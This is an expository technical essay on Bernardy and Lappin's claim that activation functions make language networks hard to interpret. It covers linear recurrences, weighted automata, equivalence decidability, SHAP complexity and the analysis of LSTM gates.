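# Non-linear activation functions, interpretability, and the expressive power of linear alternatives

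## Linear maps, activation functions, and where LSTMs and transformers use them

In *A Neural Model for Compositional Word Embeddings and Sentence Processing*, Bernardy and Lappin (2022) argued that non-linear activation functions make transformers and LSTMs, the two network designs that have dominated language processing, hard to understand. They proposed instead a recurrent network with no activation functions, which represents each word as a matrix and processes a sentence by multiplying those matrices.

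A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and predicts the next token. Most of the weights are in matrices. Between the matrices, the network applies activation functions, which are fixed, non-linear functions that act on each number in a vector separately. Common ones are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1; and tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

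An LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, is a recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a hidden state, which a fixed rule, the recurrent cell, updates at every step. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in most current large language models, has no running state of this kind. It processes the tokens of a text in parallel, and the result for each token can depend on the others. The word "linear" needs some care when judging Bernardy and Lappin's claim, because researchers apply it to at least three quite different kinds of recurrent network.

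### Linear and affine maps

A function f from vectors to vectors is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for any number c. In coordinates, every linear function is multiplication by a fixed matrix, and applying one linear function after another means multiplying by the product of their matrices. Bernardy and Lappin explain both facts at length in *Unitary Recurrent Networks* because, they say, current work on deep learning tends to take them for granted. An affine map, f(x) = Wx + b, adds a constant vector b. It is not strictly linear, since it sends zero to b, but the difference is mostly a matter of notation. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020) point out in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that appending a 1 to every input vector turns b into one more column of the matrix.

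The product rule is the reason why a stack of linear layers can do no more than one layer. Take a first layer that multiplies by A and a second that multiplies by B:

```
A = (  1  -1 )      B = ( 1  1 )      BA = (  0  0 )
    ( -1   1 )          ( 0  1 )           ( -1  1 )
```

Multiplying once by BA gives the same output as the two layers for every input. For example, both give (0, −2) for the input (3, 1). A single matrix could likewise replace a hundred such layers.

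With a ReLU between the two layers, the first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero, and the first output of the second layer becomes the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|. No single matrix computes this function, even with a constant vector added. The function is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any affine map with those values gives 2 at (1, 1), where the correct value is 0. The network still acts as a matrix on any one input, but which matrix depends on the input. When x₁ is larger, the ReLU switches off the second row of A, and when x₂ is larger, it switches off the first. A layer with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such on-off patterns.

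### The LSTM

In *Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax*, Bernardy and Lappin (2022) compared their own network with an LSTM. That LSTM computes one time step as follows, where ⊙ is the element-by-element product of two vectors.

```
v(t) = h(t-1) joined end to end with x(t)
f(t) = σ(Wf v(t) + bf)                   forget gate
i(t) = σ(Wi v(t) + bi)                   input gate
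o(t) = σ(Wo v(t) + bo)                   output gate
g(t) = tanh(Wc v(t) + bc)                candidate
c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t-1)  +  i(t) ⊙ g(t)     cell state
h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))                 hidden state
```

(Their printed equations have a sigmoid in the candidate line. The diagram in their later chapter has tanh, which is the usual choice.)

An LSTM applies a sigmoid in each of its three gates and uses tanh twice, on the candidate and on the cell state before the output gate scales it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that scales another vector. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the tanh of the new cell state is passed to h(t).

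The three element-wise products involve no activation function, but they are also non-linear, because doubling both factors quadruples the product. In the cell-state equation, the forget gate depends on h(t−1), which depends on c(t−1), so the cell multiplies one function of the past by another. An LSTM cell with every sigmoid and tanh removed would therefore compute polynomials whose degree grows with each step.

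### The transformer block

A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) gives the standard layout: an attention layer, in which the tokens interact, then a small feedforward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which treats each token separately. Each part adds its output to its input. With normalisation before each part, and with only one of the several attention "heads" that run in parallel, a block is:

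```
u = x + softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V       Q, K, V: three linear maps of norm(x)
y = u + W2 φ(W1 norm(u) + b1) + b2      φ: an activation function
norm(x) = x / √var(x)
```

In a transformer, additions and multiplications by weight matrices are linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, identifies the non-linear parts as softmax attention, the activation function in the MLP, and normalisation.

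Softmax takes a list of scores, raises e to the power of each, and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to 1. For each token, attention compares the token's row of Q with the rows of K to get scores, applies softmax to them, and uses the results as weights to average the vectors in V. Multiplication also makes attention non-linear. Without the softmax, attention would still multiply three linear maps of the same input together, which gives a cubic polynomial.

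In the MLP, the function φ was originally a ReLU. Llama 3, one of the models that Golden examined, uses a gated version called SwiGLU, which passes one linear map of the input through z·σ(z) and multiplies the result element by element with a second linear map of the input. Normalisation is also non-linear, because it rescales a vector by a factor that depends on every number in that vector. Doubling the input leaves the output of normalisation unchanged, whereas it would double the output of a linear map.

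"Locally linear", the term in Golden's title, describes a weaker property than linearity. If we fix the attention weights, gates and variances at the values they take for a particular text, the rest of the computation multiplies the input vectors by a set of matrices, which differ from text to text.

### What people mean by a linear recurrence

The narrowest meaning is a fixed-matrix cell, h' = Ah + Bx, with the same A and B for every input. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) presents it as the classic state-space model, linear in both its input and its state. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) gives the state of such a cell after t steps, starting from zero, as the sum of A^(t−s)·Bx(s) over all steps s up to t. Each input's contribution thus depends only on that input and its age, so later inputs cannot change how the cell treats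 what it has already stored.

A stack of fixed-matrix cells is still a linear function of its inputs, but it does not collapse into one cell of the same size, as Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*. Their test case is a network that must repeat the first number of each input p steps later. With L layers of n units, the delay can be at most L(n − 1) steps, so each added layer lengthens the memory. The gain comes from the extra units, which store more values. A single layer with nL units is at least as capable, though it needs more weights.

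In an input-dependent linear cell, h' = A(x)h + b(x), the input x determines the matrix that multiplies the state h. Bernardy and Lappin's unitary recurrent network (URN) uses such a cell, with b(x) = 0 and length-preserving matrices. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and the cell multiplies it by −1 when the input is 1 and by 1 when the input is 0. The sign of the state then shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The cell is linear in its state but not in its inputs, because the state depends on the product of the matrices for successive inputs. Lizaire and colleagues note that when A(x) is a linear function of x, the result is a polynomial in the inputs.

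*Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) measures how much this changes in practice. The paper compares networks trained to predict the next character of Text8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text in 27 characters, by their error in bits per character (lower is better). A fixed-matrix network scored 3.1 at every size tested, only slightly better than Naive Bayes, which treats the earlier characters as independent clues and scored 3.3. Adding a non-linear readout lowered the network's error to 2.15. The paper's own cell, which has one matrix and one constant vector for each character and no activation function, scored 1.58 at the largest size, against 1.59 for an LSTM. At the smallest size, it scored 1.92, against 1.85 for the LSTM. Since extra size did not help the fixed-matrix networks, most of the gain must come from using a different matrix for each character.

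In the third usage, now current among people who build language models, a linear RNN is a deep network whose recurrences are linear in the state and whose other layers are nonlinear. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), each layer updates a matrix-valued state by H' = A(x)H + B(x) and then passes it through a decoder, which typically contains a feedforward network. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use the term for designs such as S4, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7. Their own 7-billion-parameter model alternates three layers of a DeltaNet variant with one layer of attention, and they list Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear among other recent models that mix linear RNN layers with attention. Lizaire and colleagues (2026) instead use "linear RNN" for a fixed-matrix network with no activation function anywhere, so a theorem about one kind of linear RNN need not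 hold for the other.

In these deep networks, the choice of matrix also involves non-linear steps. Elsayed and colleagues use a sigmoid to set how strongly an input acts on part of the state, and *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) does not assume that the map from input to matrix is linear. This hardly matters in a single cell that reads words from a finite vocabulary, because the map from words to matrices is a lookup table, however one computes its entries. (Bernardy and Lappin compute theirs with a matrix exponential, which is non-linear, and still end up with one fixed matrix per word.) It matters a good deal in the upper layers of a deep network, where x is a vector that the lower layers have already computed from the text so far, so the choice of matrix depends on that text in a non-linear way.

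Designers keep the recurrence linear in the state mainly for speed. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a computer can process separate stretches of a text in parallel and then combine the results, whereas an LSTM has to go through the text in order.

### The readout

Almost all of these networks use a non-linear step to produce their predictions. In the URN and the cell of Foerster and colleagues, a final affine map scores every possible next symbol, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A network that only has to accept or reject a string usually compares one score with a threshold. Foerster and colleagues mention an exception, the observable operator model, in which a linear function of the state must itself be a correctly normalised probability. They note that this strongly constrains the weights and the choice of training method.

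A softmax at the readout is a much milder non-linearity than one inside a transformer block. Its output does not feed back into the state, and it preserves the ranking of the scores, so the symbol with the highest linear score is also the most probable.

### Weighted finite automata

Theorists study the input-dependent linear cell under another name. A weighted finite automaton (WFA) consists of a start vector α, one square matrix A for each symbol of a finite alphabet, and an end vector ω. It gives the string x₁x₂…x_k the value

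f(x₁x₂…x_k) = αᵀ A(x₁) A(x₂) ⋯ A(x_k) ω.

Here is one that counts the letter a in strings of a's and b's:

```
α = (1, 0)      A(a) = ( 1  1 )      A(b) = ( 1  0 )      ω = (0, 1)
                       ( 0  1 )             ( 0  1 )
```

The row starts as (1, 0). Each a adds the first entry to the second and each b changes nothing, so after k a's the row is (1, k), and ω picks out k. The first entry stays 1 and is the appended 1 that turns an affine update into a linear one.

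Read from left to right, the formula is a recurrent network in which the row vector is the hidden state and each symbol multiplies it by a matrix. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018) states that, for discrete symbols, WFAs are exactly equivalent to recurrent networks that multiply state by input and have no activation function. Every score a URN computes before its softmax is, up to a constant, the value of a WFA whose matrices preserve vector length.

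### Expressive power and what training finds

The expressive power of an architecture is the set of functions or languages it can compute with some choice of weights. Results about it often rest on idealised arithmetic. Lizaire and colleagues recall that recurrent networks with activation functions can in principle carry out any computation, but only with infinite precision or unlimited time. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* analyses the same linear recurrence under several models of arithmetic and finds that its expressive power depends on which model is used. The two examples above show how that can happen. The even-or-odd cell uses only the numbers 1 and −1, while the counting automaton needs a larger number for every *a* it reads and will overflow any fixed number of bits.

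A network that can express a task may still fail to learn it in training. The clearest cases concern state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of a changing situation, such as the order of objects being shuffled. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that a state-space model gains expressive power for state tracking when its transition matrix depends fully on the input. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026), Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues determined exactly which state-tracking tasks a stack of k layers can express if every transition matrix is diagonal, meaning that it only rescales each entry of the state. Their theorem shows that two layers are enough for shuffles of three objects, but the multi-layer models they trained often failed to learn tasks where order matters. According to *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent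 Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), training such models often fails to find a solution that works on longer sequences, even with three objects. Conversely, a network that cannot express a task at every length may still get all the short strings in a test set right.

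## The argument that activation functions make a network opaque

Bernardy and Lappin base their argument on matrix multiplication. Their network reads a word x by multiplying the state by a matrix Q(x), so a phrase or a whole sentence also has a single matrix, the product of its words' matrices. This means that linear cells are closed under composition. They stress that this needs no experiment, because it follows from the associativity of matrix multiplication.

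Their next premise is that a researcher can study a word's effect apart from its context. If two states differ by a vector d before the network reads the word x, they differ by Q(x)d afterwards, whatever the two states were. So the matrix Q(x) alone determines what the word preserves, shrinks or mixes.

When words and phrases are all matrices, linear algebra can be used to analyze them at every point in a sentence. For example, the squared distance between a word's matrix and the identity matrix, divided by the number of dimensions, is the average squared distance by which the word moves a state of length 1. The length of a word's vector in an LSTM doesn't measure the word's effect in this way, because the vector passes through several matrices and activation functions before it affects the state. Bernardy and Lappin say that to find out what syntax a transformer represents, researchers have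 to use probes, which are small models trained to predict a sentence's structure from the network's vectors.

The final premise is that activation functions destroy all of this. The fullest version is in the chapter *Unitary Recurrent Networks*, where Bernardy and Lappin concede that any recurrent network, including an LSTM, can be made compositional. We can treat each word as a function from old states to new states, and each phrase as the composition of its words' functions. They object that phrases in a non-linear network have no short description. For the LSTM, they see no representation simpler than arbitrary functions from vectors to vectors, and even if a state had only ten possible values, there would be ten billion functions from states to states. By contrast, a linear function on a 50-number state can be specified with 2,500 numbers, and a length-preserving one with 1,225.

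The argument applies to any non-linearity in the state, not just activation functions. An LSTM without its activation functions would still multiply parts of its state together, so its phrases would have no matrices either. The chapter's objection to transformers is different. The output of every attention head depends on all the input positions, so no phrase has a representation that depends on its own words alone. That would still be true of attention without a softmax.

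### Two words and two bends

Closure fails even when the state is a single number. Suppose one word maps the state h to ReLU(h − 1) and the next word maps it to ReLU(1 − h).

```
state before the phrase     0     1     1.5    2     3
after the first word        0     0     0.5    1     2
after the second word       1     1     0.5    0     0
```

As a function of the starting state h, the phrase's output is 1 up to h = 1, falls linearly to 0 at h = 2, and stays at 0 after that. This function has two bends, and a word of the form ReLU(wh + b) has at most one, so no single word of this form can compute it. Without the ReLUs, the two words would be h − 1 and 1 − h, and the phrase would be 2 − h, which is a single affine map like each of the words.

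The first word sends states 0 and 1 to the same state but keeps states 2 and 3 one unit apart. Here too, whether it preserves a distinction depends on the state the earlier words produced.

The phrase still has a fairly short formula, 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2), which uses two ReLUs side by side. Longer phrases can produce far more complicated functions. The function T(h) = 2·ReLU(h) − 4·ReLU(h − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as h goes from ½ to 1. Applying T a second time produces a full rise and fall on each half, which makes four straight pieces, and every further application doubles the number of pieces. A recurrent cell with two ReLU units can apply T each time it reads a certain word, so after ten repetitions its state is a 1,024-piece function of its starting value.

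*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a similar construction by Matus Telgarsky, in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. Each neuron in a new layer can split every piece made by earlier layers, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. But *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) points out that when few units in a layer are active, later layers cannot divide the input into as many pieces.

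A function can have many pieces and still be easy to understand. For example, "apply T ten times" completely describes the 1,024-piece function. The number of pieces shows only that listing them is a bad way to describe the function. Arguing that no good description is available requires results that cover every possible method of analysis, which come from the theory of computation.

### Deciding whether two networks are the same

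In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) measure a network's interpretability by how hard it is to extract a finite-state machine from it, though they grant that a rigorous definition is still an open question. We then ask what an algorithm can work out from the weights alone about the network's behaviour on all strings. Two basic problems are deciding whether two networks compute the same function (equivalence) and finding the smallest network that computes a given function (minimisation). Solving equivalence would let a researcher check that a simplified model is faithful to the original.

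Both problems have efficient solutions for weighted finite automata, which are the same thing as linear cells. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, traces these solutions to a 1961 paper by Schützenberger. For example, the earlier automaton counts the letter a, and its state after k a's and m b's is the row (1, k). Another automaton keeps the length of the string and the number of b's in the row (1, k + m, m), and subtracts the number of b's from the length at the end. To compare the two automata, we join their rows into one, with a minus sign on the second, so that a single end vector gives the difference between their outputs.

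```
string     joined row                 difference in output
empty      (1, 0, -1,  0,  0)         0
a          (1, 1, -1, -1,  0)         0
b          (1, 0, -1, -1, -1)         0
```

The next strings to try are aa, ab, ba and bb, and their rows are linear combinations of the three above. For instance, the row for aa is twice the row for a minus the row for the empty string. The algorithm can stop after these seven strings. Multiplying a combination of rows by a letter's matrix gives the same combination of the longer strings' rows, so the row for every longer string is also a combination of these three, and the difference in output for that string must be 0. This step would fail with a ReLU after each multiplication, because the ReLU of a combination is not generally the same combination of the ReLUs.

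For automata with n₁ and n₂ states, at most n₁ + n₂ rows can be independent. Kiefer shows that the number of arithmetic operations grows as (n₁ + n₂)³ times the size of the alphabet, and that if the automata differ, they differ on some string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) uses the same reduction to a single difference automaton and adds randomised algorithms that run quickly on parallel machines.

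Minimisation takes two reduction steps, as *Bideterministic Weighted Automata* (2023) also notes. One discards every direction in the state space that no string can reach. The other merges states that give the same output however the string continues. In the example, the second automaton's future outputs depend only on the first entry of its row and on the second entry minus the third, so two numbers are enough. Kiefer also proves that any two minimal automata for the same function are identical up to a change of coordinates. This matters for interpretation because the function, rather than an accident of training, determines the structure of a minimal automaton.

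The equivalence test still works with a softmax readout. Two such readouts give the same probabilities exactly when the difference between any two scores is the same in both, and each difference is the output of a weighted automaton. The test can therefore determine whether two unitary recurrent networks always make the same predictions.

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, asked the same questions about language models with a softmax readout and the cell h' = ReLU(Wh + b(x)). They proved that four problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every network:

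- whether two networks give every string the same probability;
- whether a smaller network, with a given number of hidden units, could replace a network;
- whether the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, in which case the network is called consistent;
- whether any string has a probability above a given threshold.

The proofs rest on a 1995 theorem by Siegelmann and Sontag, which implies that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Chen and colleagues construct a network that reads a string of a's while simulating a chosen machine. While the machine runs, the network assigns probability one half each to "another a" and "end of string". If the machine halts, these probabilities change at that step. The network is therefore equivalent to a trivial one, which always assigns one half to each, if and only if the machine never halts.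 Deciding whether the two networks are equivalent would mean deciding whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do for every machine. The proof for minimisation uses the same network, which can be reduced to zero hidden units if and only if the machine never halts.

Without its ReLU, this cell is Wh + b(x), a fixed-matrix cell, to which Kiefer's algorithm applies. The readout is the same in both cases. So for equivalence the comparison is clean, and adding a ReLU to the recurrence turns a problem with a cubic-time solution into one with no general solution. (Chen and colleagues remark in passing that equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic weighted automata as well. That would remove the contrast, but Kiefer's algorithm covers those automata whenever the weights are rational numbers.)

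Marzouk and de la Higuera extended the result to comparisons between a ReLU network and an automaton, even one with a single state. As a result, no algorithm can compute a distance between the two in general, and researchers who extract automata from trained networks to explain them have no general way to check that an extraction is exact. Restricting the comparison to strings of at most m symbols makes it decidable but still EXP-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Part of that difficulty comes from writing m in binary, since a few digits can specify a very large limit.

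The contrast is smaller when searching for the most probable string. For a consistent ReLU network, an algorithm can list strings until the remaining probability is below the threshold, although Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula bounds the length of the best string. If we only allow strings of polynomial length, the problem is NP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. But they also list the best-string problem as NP-complete for nondeterministic probabilistic automata, which have no activation functions.

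### Attributing an output to words

Another way to test transparency is to ask how much each word contributed to an output. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) observed that researchers who approximate neural networks with weighted automata assume the automata are more transparent, but that the literature contained no formal argument for this assumption. They proposed to give one using SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular attribution method.

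SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. For a text of n words, the SHAP value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other words. This is the average change in the output when word i arrives, if the words arrive in random order. Suppose a sentiment model gives "good" a score of 1, "not good" a score of −1, and "not" or an empty text a score of 0. Adding "not" to an empty text changes nothing, and adding it to "good" lowers the score by 2, so its SHAP value is −1. The value for "good" is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0.

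SHAP variants differ in how they treat a missing word. Baseline SHAP replaces it with the word at the same position in a fixed reference text. Interventional SHAP replaces it with a random word, drawn regardless of the remaining words. Conditional SHAP averages over whole texts that contain the remaining words, so the replacements fit their context. In every variant, a 20-word sentence has more than half a million sets S for each word, and the question is whether an algorithm can avoid going through them all.

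*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compiles results on how hard it is to compute Shapley values for many types of model. The difficulty depends partly on the distribution of texts. The table gives the results for explaining a single output. A hidden Markov model is a random process that produces each word from a hidden state, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula.

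| Variant | Weighted automaton | ReLU recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| Interventional | Polynomial time for independent words, a finite dataset or a hidden Markov model | NP-hard for independent words and hidden Markov models; coNP-hard for a finite dataset |
| Conditional | Polynomial time for independent words; NP-hard for a finite dataset; #P-hard for hidden Markov models | NP-hard for independent words and hidden Markov models |

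The easy cases depend on linearity. Suppose some words are missing and we want the average output over all possible replacements. If the words are independent, the average of the matrix products equals the product of the average matrices, so one multiplication per word replaces an exponentially long sum. This shortcut fails with ReLUs between the matrices, because the average of the ReLUs can differ from the ReLU of the average. For example, the states −1 and 1 have an average of 0, whose ReLU is 0, but the average of their ReLUs is ½.

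The conditional variant is hard to compute even for automata when the texts come from a finite dataset or a hidden Markov model. In the 2024 paper, Marzouk and de la Higuera found that it takes polynomial time in an intermediate case, where each word depends only on the one before it. These cases differ in the distribution of texts, so a linear model does not guarantee that explanations can be computed efficiently.

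The table also overstates what the ReLU contributes, because the automaton outputs a number, whereas the recurrent network outputs yes or no depending on whether its score reaches a threshold. A threshold alone can make SHAP hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues found that computing baseline and interventional SHAP takes polynomial time for groups of decision trees that output a number, but is NP-hard for groups that output a class.

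Their proof for the baseline row starts from weighted voting, where a set of voters wins if its votes reach a quota. Deciding whether a given voter ever makes a difference is coNP-complete. A linear cell can add up the votes, and a threshold at the readout can apply the quota, so baseline SHAP is also coNP-hard for a linear cell with a yes-or-no readout. The contrast in the table still holds if both models output numbers, because a ReLU cell can apply the quota inside its own state and a linear cell cannot. The ReLU cell does this by computing ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q), which is 1 when a whole-number total s reaches the quota q and 0 otherwise. For a network like Bernardy and Lappin's, attributing a linear score to words is therefore easy, but attributing the probability computed from it may not be.

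In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) extended the easy cases to a broader family of models. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a tensor network combines several tensors by multiplying entries and summing over shared indices. If the tensors form a chain, the network is called a tensor train. It is a weighted automaton for texts of a fixed length, except that the matrices can differ from position to position. They proved that computing interventional SHAP for tensor trains and linear recurrent networks is in the class NC², which means that with enough parallel processors the running time grows only as the square of the logarithm of the input size.

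For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, however, the same problem is #P-hard. These networks only add and multiply, so removing activation functions is not enough to make attribution easy. It is also not always necessary, as the paper's results on binarized neural networks show. These networks use a sign function as their activation function, and their weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing SHAP for them is hard even with a single hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed, however deep the network is.

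### Worst cases and trained networks

The main objection to this argument is that hardness results describe the worst network of a given type, which a trained network may not resemble. A network that simulates a Turing machine has to store the machine's memory in the digits of a few numbers, which takes unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that with finite precision, a ReLU recurrent network is equivalent to a finite automaton, and equivalence becomes decidable. Deciding it is still difficult in practice, because 50 units of 32 bits each have 2^1600 possible states, far too many to list.

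Hanin and Rolnick provide the best evidence that typical networks are simpler than the extremes. They proved that in a ReLU network with random weights, the average number of linear pieces along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not exponentially with depth. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, reaching between 95% and 98% accuracy, and counted the pieces along lines through the training images. The count started very close to the number of neurons and stayed within a small factor of it throughout training. The extreme cases are also fragile. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of Telgarsky's sawtooth network removed most of its teeth. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the number of on-off patterns stays far below its maximum even in networks trained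 to memorise their data, where more patterns would help.

These findings weaken the argument from the number of pieces, but they do not transfer directly to language models. The networks tested were feedforward, whereas a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, as the folding example does. A network can also have a modest number of pieces along a line and a huge number overall. Hanin and Rolnick suggest, without proof, that the total number of pieces grows as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. For one of their networks, with 192 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, that formula exceeds 2^192, the number of on-off patterns that 192 neurons can have, so it sets no useful limit.

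Defenders of the argument can also reply that a worst-case theorem is about what can be guaranteed. For linear cells, one practical procedure works for every network. Comparing two 50-unit networks with a vocabulary of 50,000 words takes on the order of 50 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. For ReLU networks, a researcher has to hope that the particular network has some structure that makes it manageable, and training does not ensure this. Chen and colleagues give an example of a two-layer network whose probabilities do not add up to 1, but which training cannot change because the gradient is zero. The example is contrived, since the network starts at that point.

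The guarantee for linear cells, however, covers only exact equality, and two separately trained networks will almost never be exactly equal, even if they have learned the same thing. Exact minimisation also won't remove much from a trained network, because its slightly noisy matrices tend to use every available dimension a little. It would be more useful to know how far apart two models can be on any string. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that finding this distance is NP-hard for a probabilistic automaton and a consistent recurrent network, with strings up to a fixed length. The recurrent network in their proof has a hidden state that never changes, so a one-state automaton could replace it. The problem is therefore also NP-hard for two models without activation functions.

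## What the gates of an LSTM hide and what can still be read

The opacity that Bernardy and Lappin find in LSTMs starts with the gates. Each gate depends on the previous hidden state, so the same word can cause the network to write, keep or erase information, depending on the words before it.

Consider an LSTM with a single unit whose output gate is always fully open, so that h = tanh(c). Suppose that when it reads a certain word, its forget gate is σ(4h), its input gate is σ(−4h) and its candidate is 0.76. From three starting points, the word does the following:

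```
old cell state               2       0      -2
forget gate                0.98    0.50    0.02
input gate                 0.02    0.50    0.98
new cell state             1.97    0.38    0.70
change                    -0.03   +0.38   +2.70
small differences times    0.99   -0.26    0.005
```

At 2, the word leaves the cell almost unchanged, while at −2 it replaces the old value with a new one. The last row gives the factor by which the word multiplies a small difference in the old cell state. Across the row, that difference goes from almost fully preserved to almost completely lost.

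A linear cell can also move different states by different amounts, so the fifth row alone does not rule one out. The LSTM sends 2 to 1.97 and −2 to 0.70. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant) that did the same would send their midpoint, 0, to 1.34, but the LSTM sends it to 0.38, so no affine map describes this word's effect on the state. For a cell with many units, the factors in the last row become a matrix of derivatives, the recurrent Jacobian. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes gating as a learned modulation of this matrix that keeps the network stable without losing too much information.

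Some newer designs remove the connection from the state to the gates. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) proposes two successors to the LSTM cell. The sLSTM keeps this connection, while the mLSTM drops it and stores its memory in a matrix C, which it updates by C' = fC + i·vkᵀ, where the gates f and i and the vectors v and k all come from the current input. A given input vector therefore always scales the whole memory by the same factor and adds the same matrix, which makes the mLSTM an input-dependent linear cell. Pöppel and colleagues removed the connection for speed, but they credit it with the LSTM's ability to track state. Their designs mix the two cells, for instance 42 mLSTM blocks with 6 sLSTM blocks. As in other deep linear RNNs, a word still has no fixed effect on the whole network.

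### Dividing an output among phrases

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduces contextual decomposition, a method for dividing an LSTM's output between a chosen phrase and everything else. At every step, it splits both the hidden state and the cell state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that comes from the remaining words and their interactions with the phrase.

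The tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs, so Murdoch and colleagues use SHAP's averaging rule to divide it among the terms. For tanh(1 + 2) ≈ 0.995, the term 1 contributes 0.762 if it comes first and 0.031 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.396, and the term 2 gets 0.599. This takes little compute because each activation function is applied to a sum of at most four terms. It does not yield the SHAP values of the words themselves. Once the gates are written as sums, multiplying out the products in the cell-state equation gives many small terms. A term is assigned to the phrase if it involves nothing outside the phrase except a bias. At the end of the text, the readout matrix turns the phrase's part of the hidden state into a score.

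They tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. For single words in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of film reviews, its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a logistic regression, against 0.72 for the next best attribution method. On Yelp reviews the correlation was only 0.52, and an older method did slightly better. The gain was clearer for phrases. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while the other methods gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score. The team also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the scores separated positive from negative phrases when the phrases were long and their sentiment opposed that of the whole review. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, and the four other methods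 ranged from 0 to 0.61.

The two parts always add up to the network's output, but the division between them depends on a convention for sharing credit. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) therefore treats the method as an approximation with low error. The tests also compare the scores with human labels and with a simpler model, so an accurate account of an LSTM that used words strangely would do badly on them.

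### Sentiment along a line

Another approach replaces the network with a linear one near the states it actually visits. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, searched trained networks for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the input is zero. Near a fixed point h\*, the network approximately follows

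h' − h\* ≈ J(h − h\*) + Kx,

where J and K are matrices of derivatives at h\*. This is a fixed-matrix cell, in which a word x contributes JᵏKx to the state k steps later. The eigenvalues of J show how long the contribution lasts. A component with eigenvalue λ fades over about 1/|ln |λ|| words, which is 1,000 words for λ = 0.999 but only 9 or 10 for λ = 0.9.

In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the search found about 500 fixed points, which lay along a nearly straight line (the "line attractor" of the title). The slowest component at each point lasted around 1,000 words and ran along the line. The next two lasted around 100 words, and most of the others faded much faster. The average review has about 175 words, so little besides the position on the line survives from beginning to end. Positive words push the state one way along the line, negative words the other way, and neutral words barely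 move it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network mostly counts positive and negative words. They found much the same mechanism in nearly all the networks they trained, across four types of recurrent cell and three datasets.

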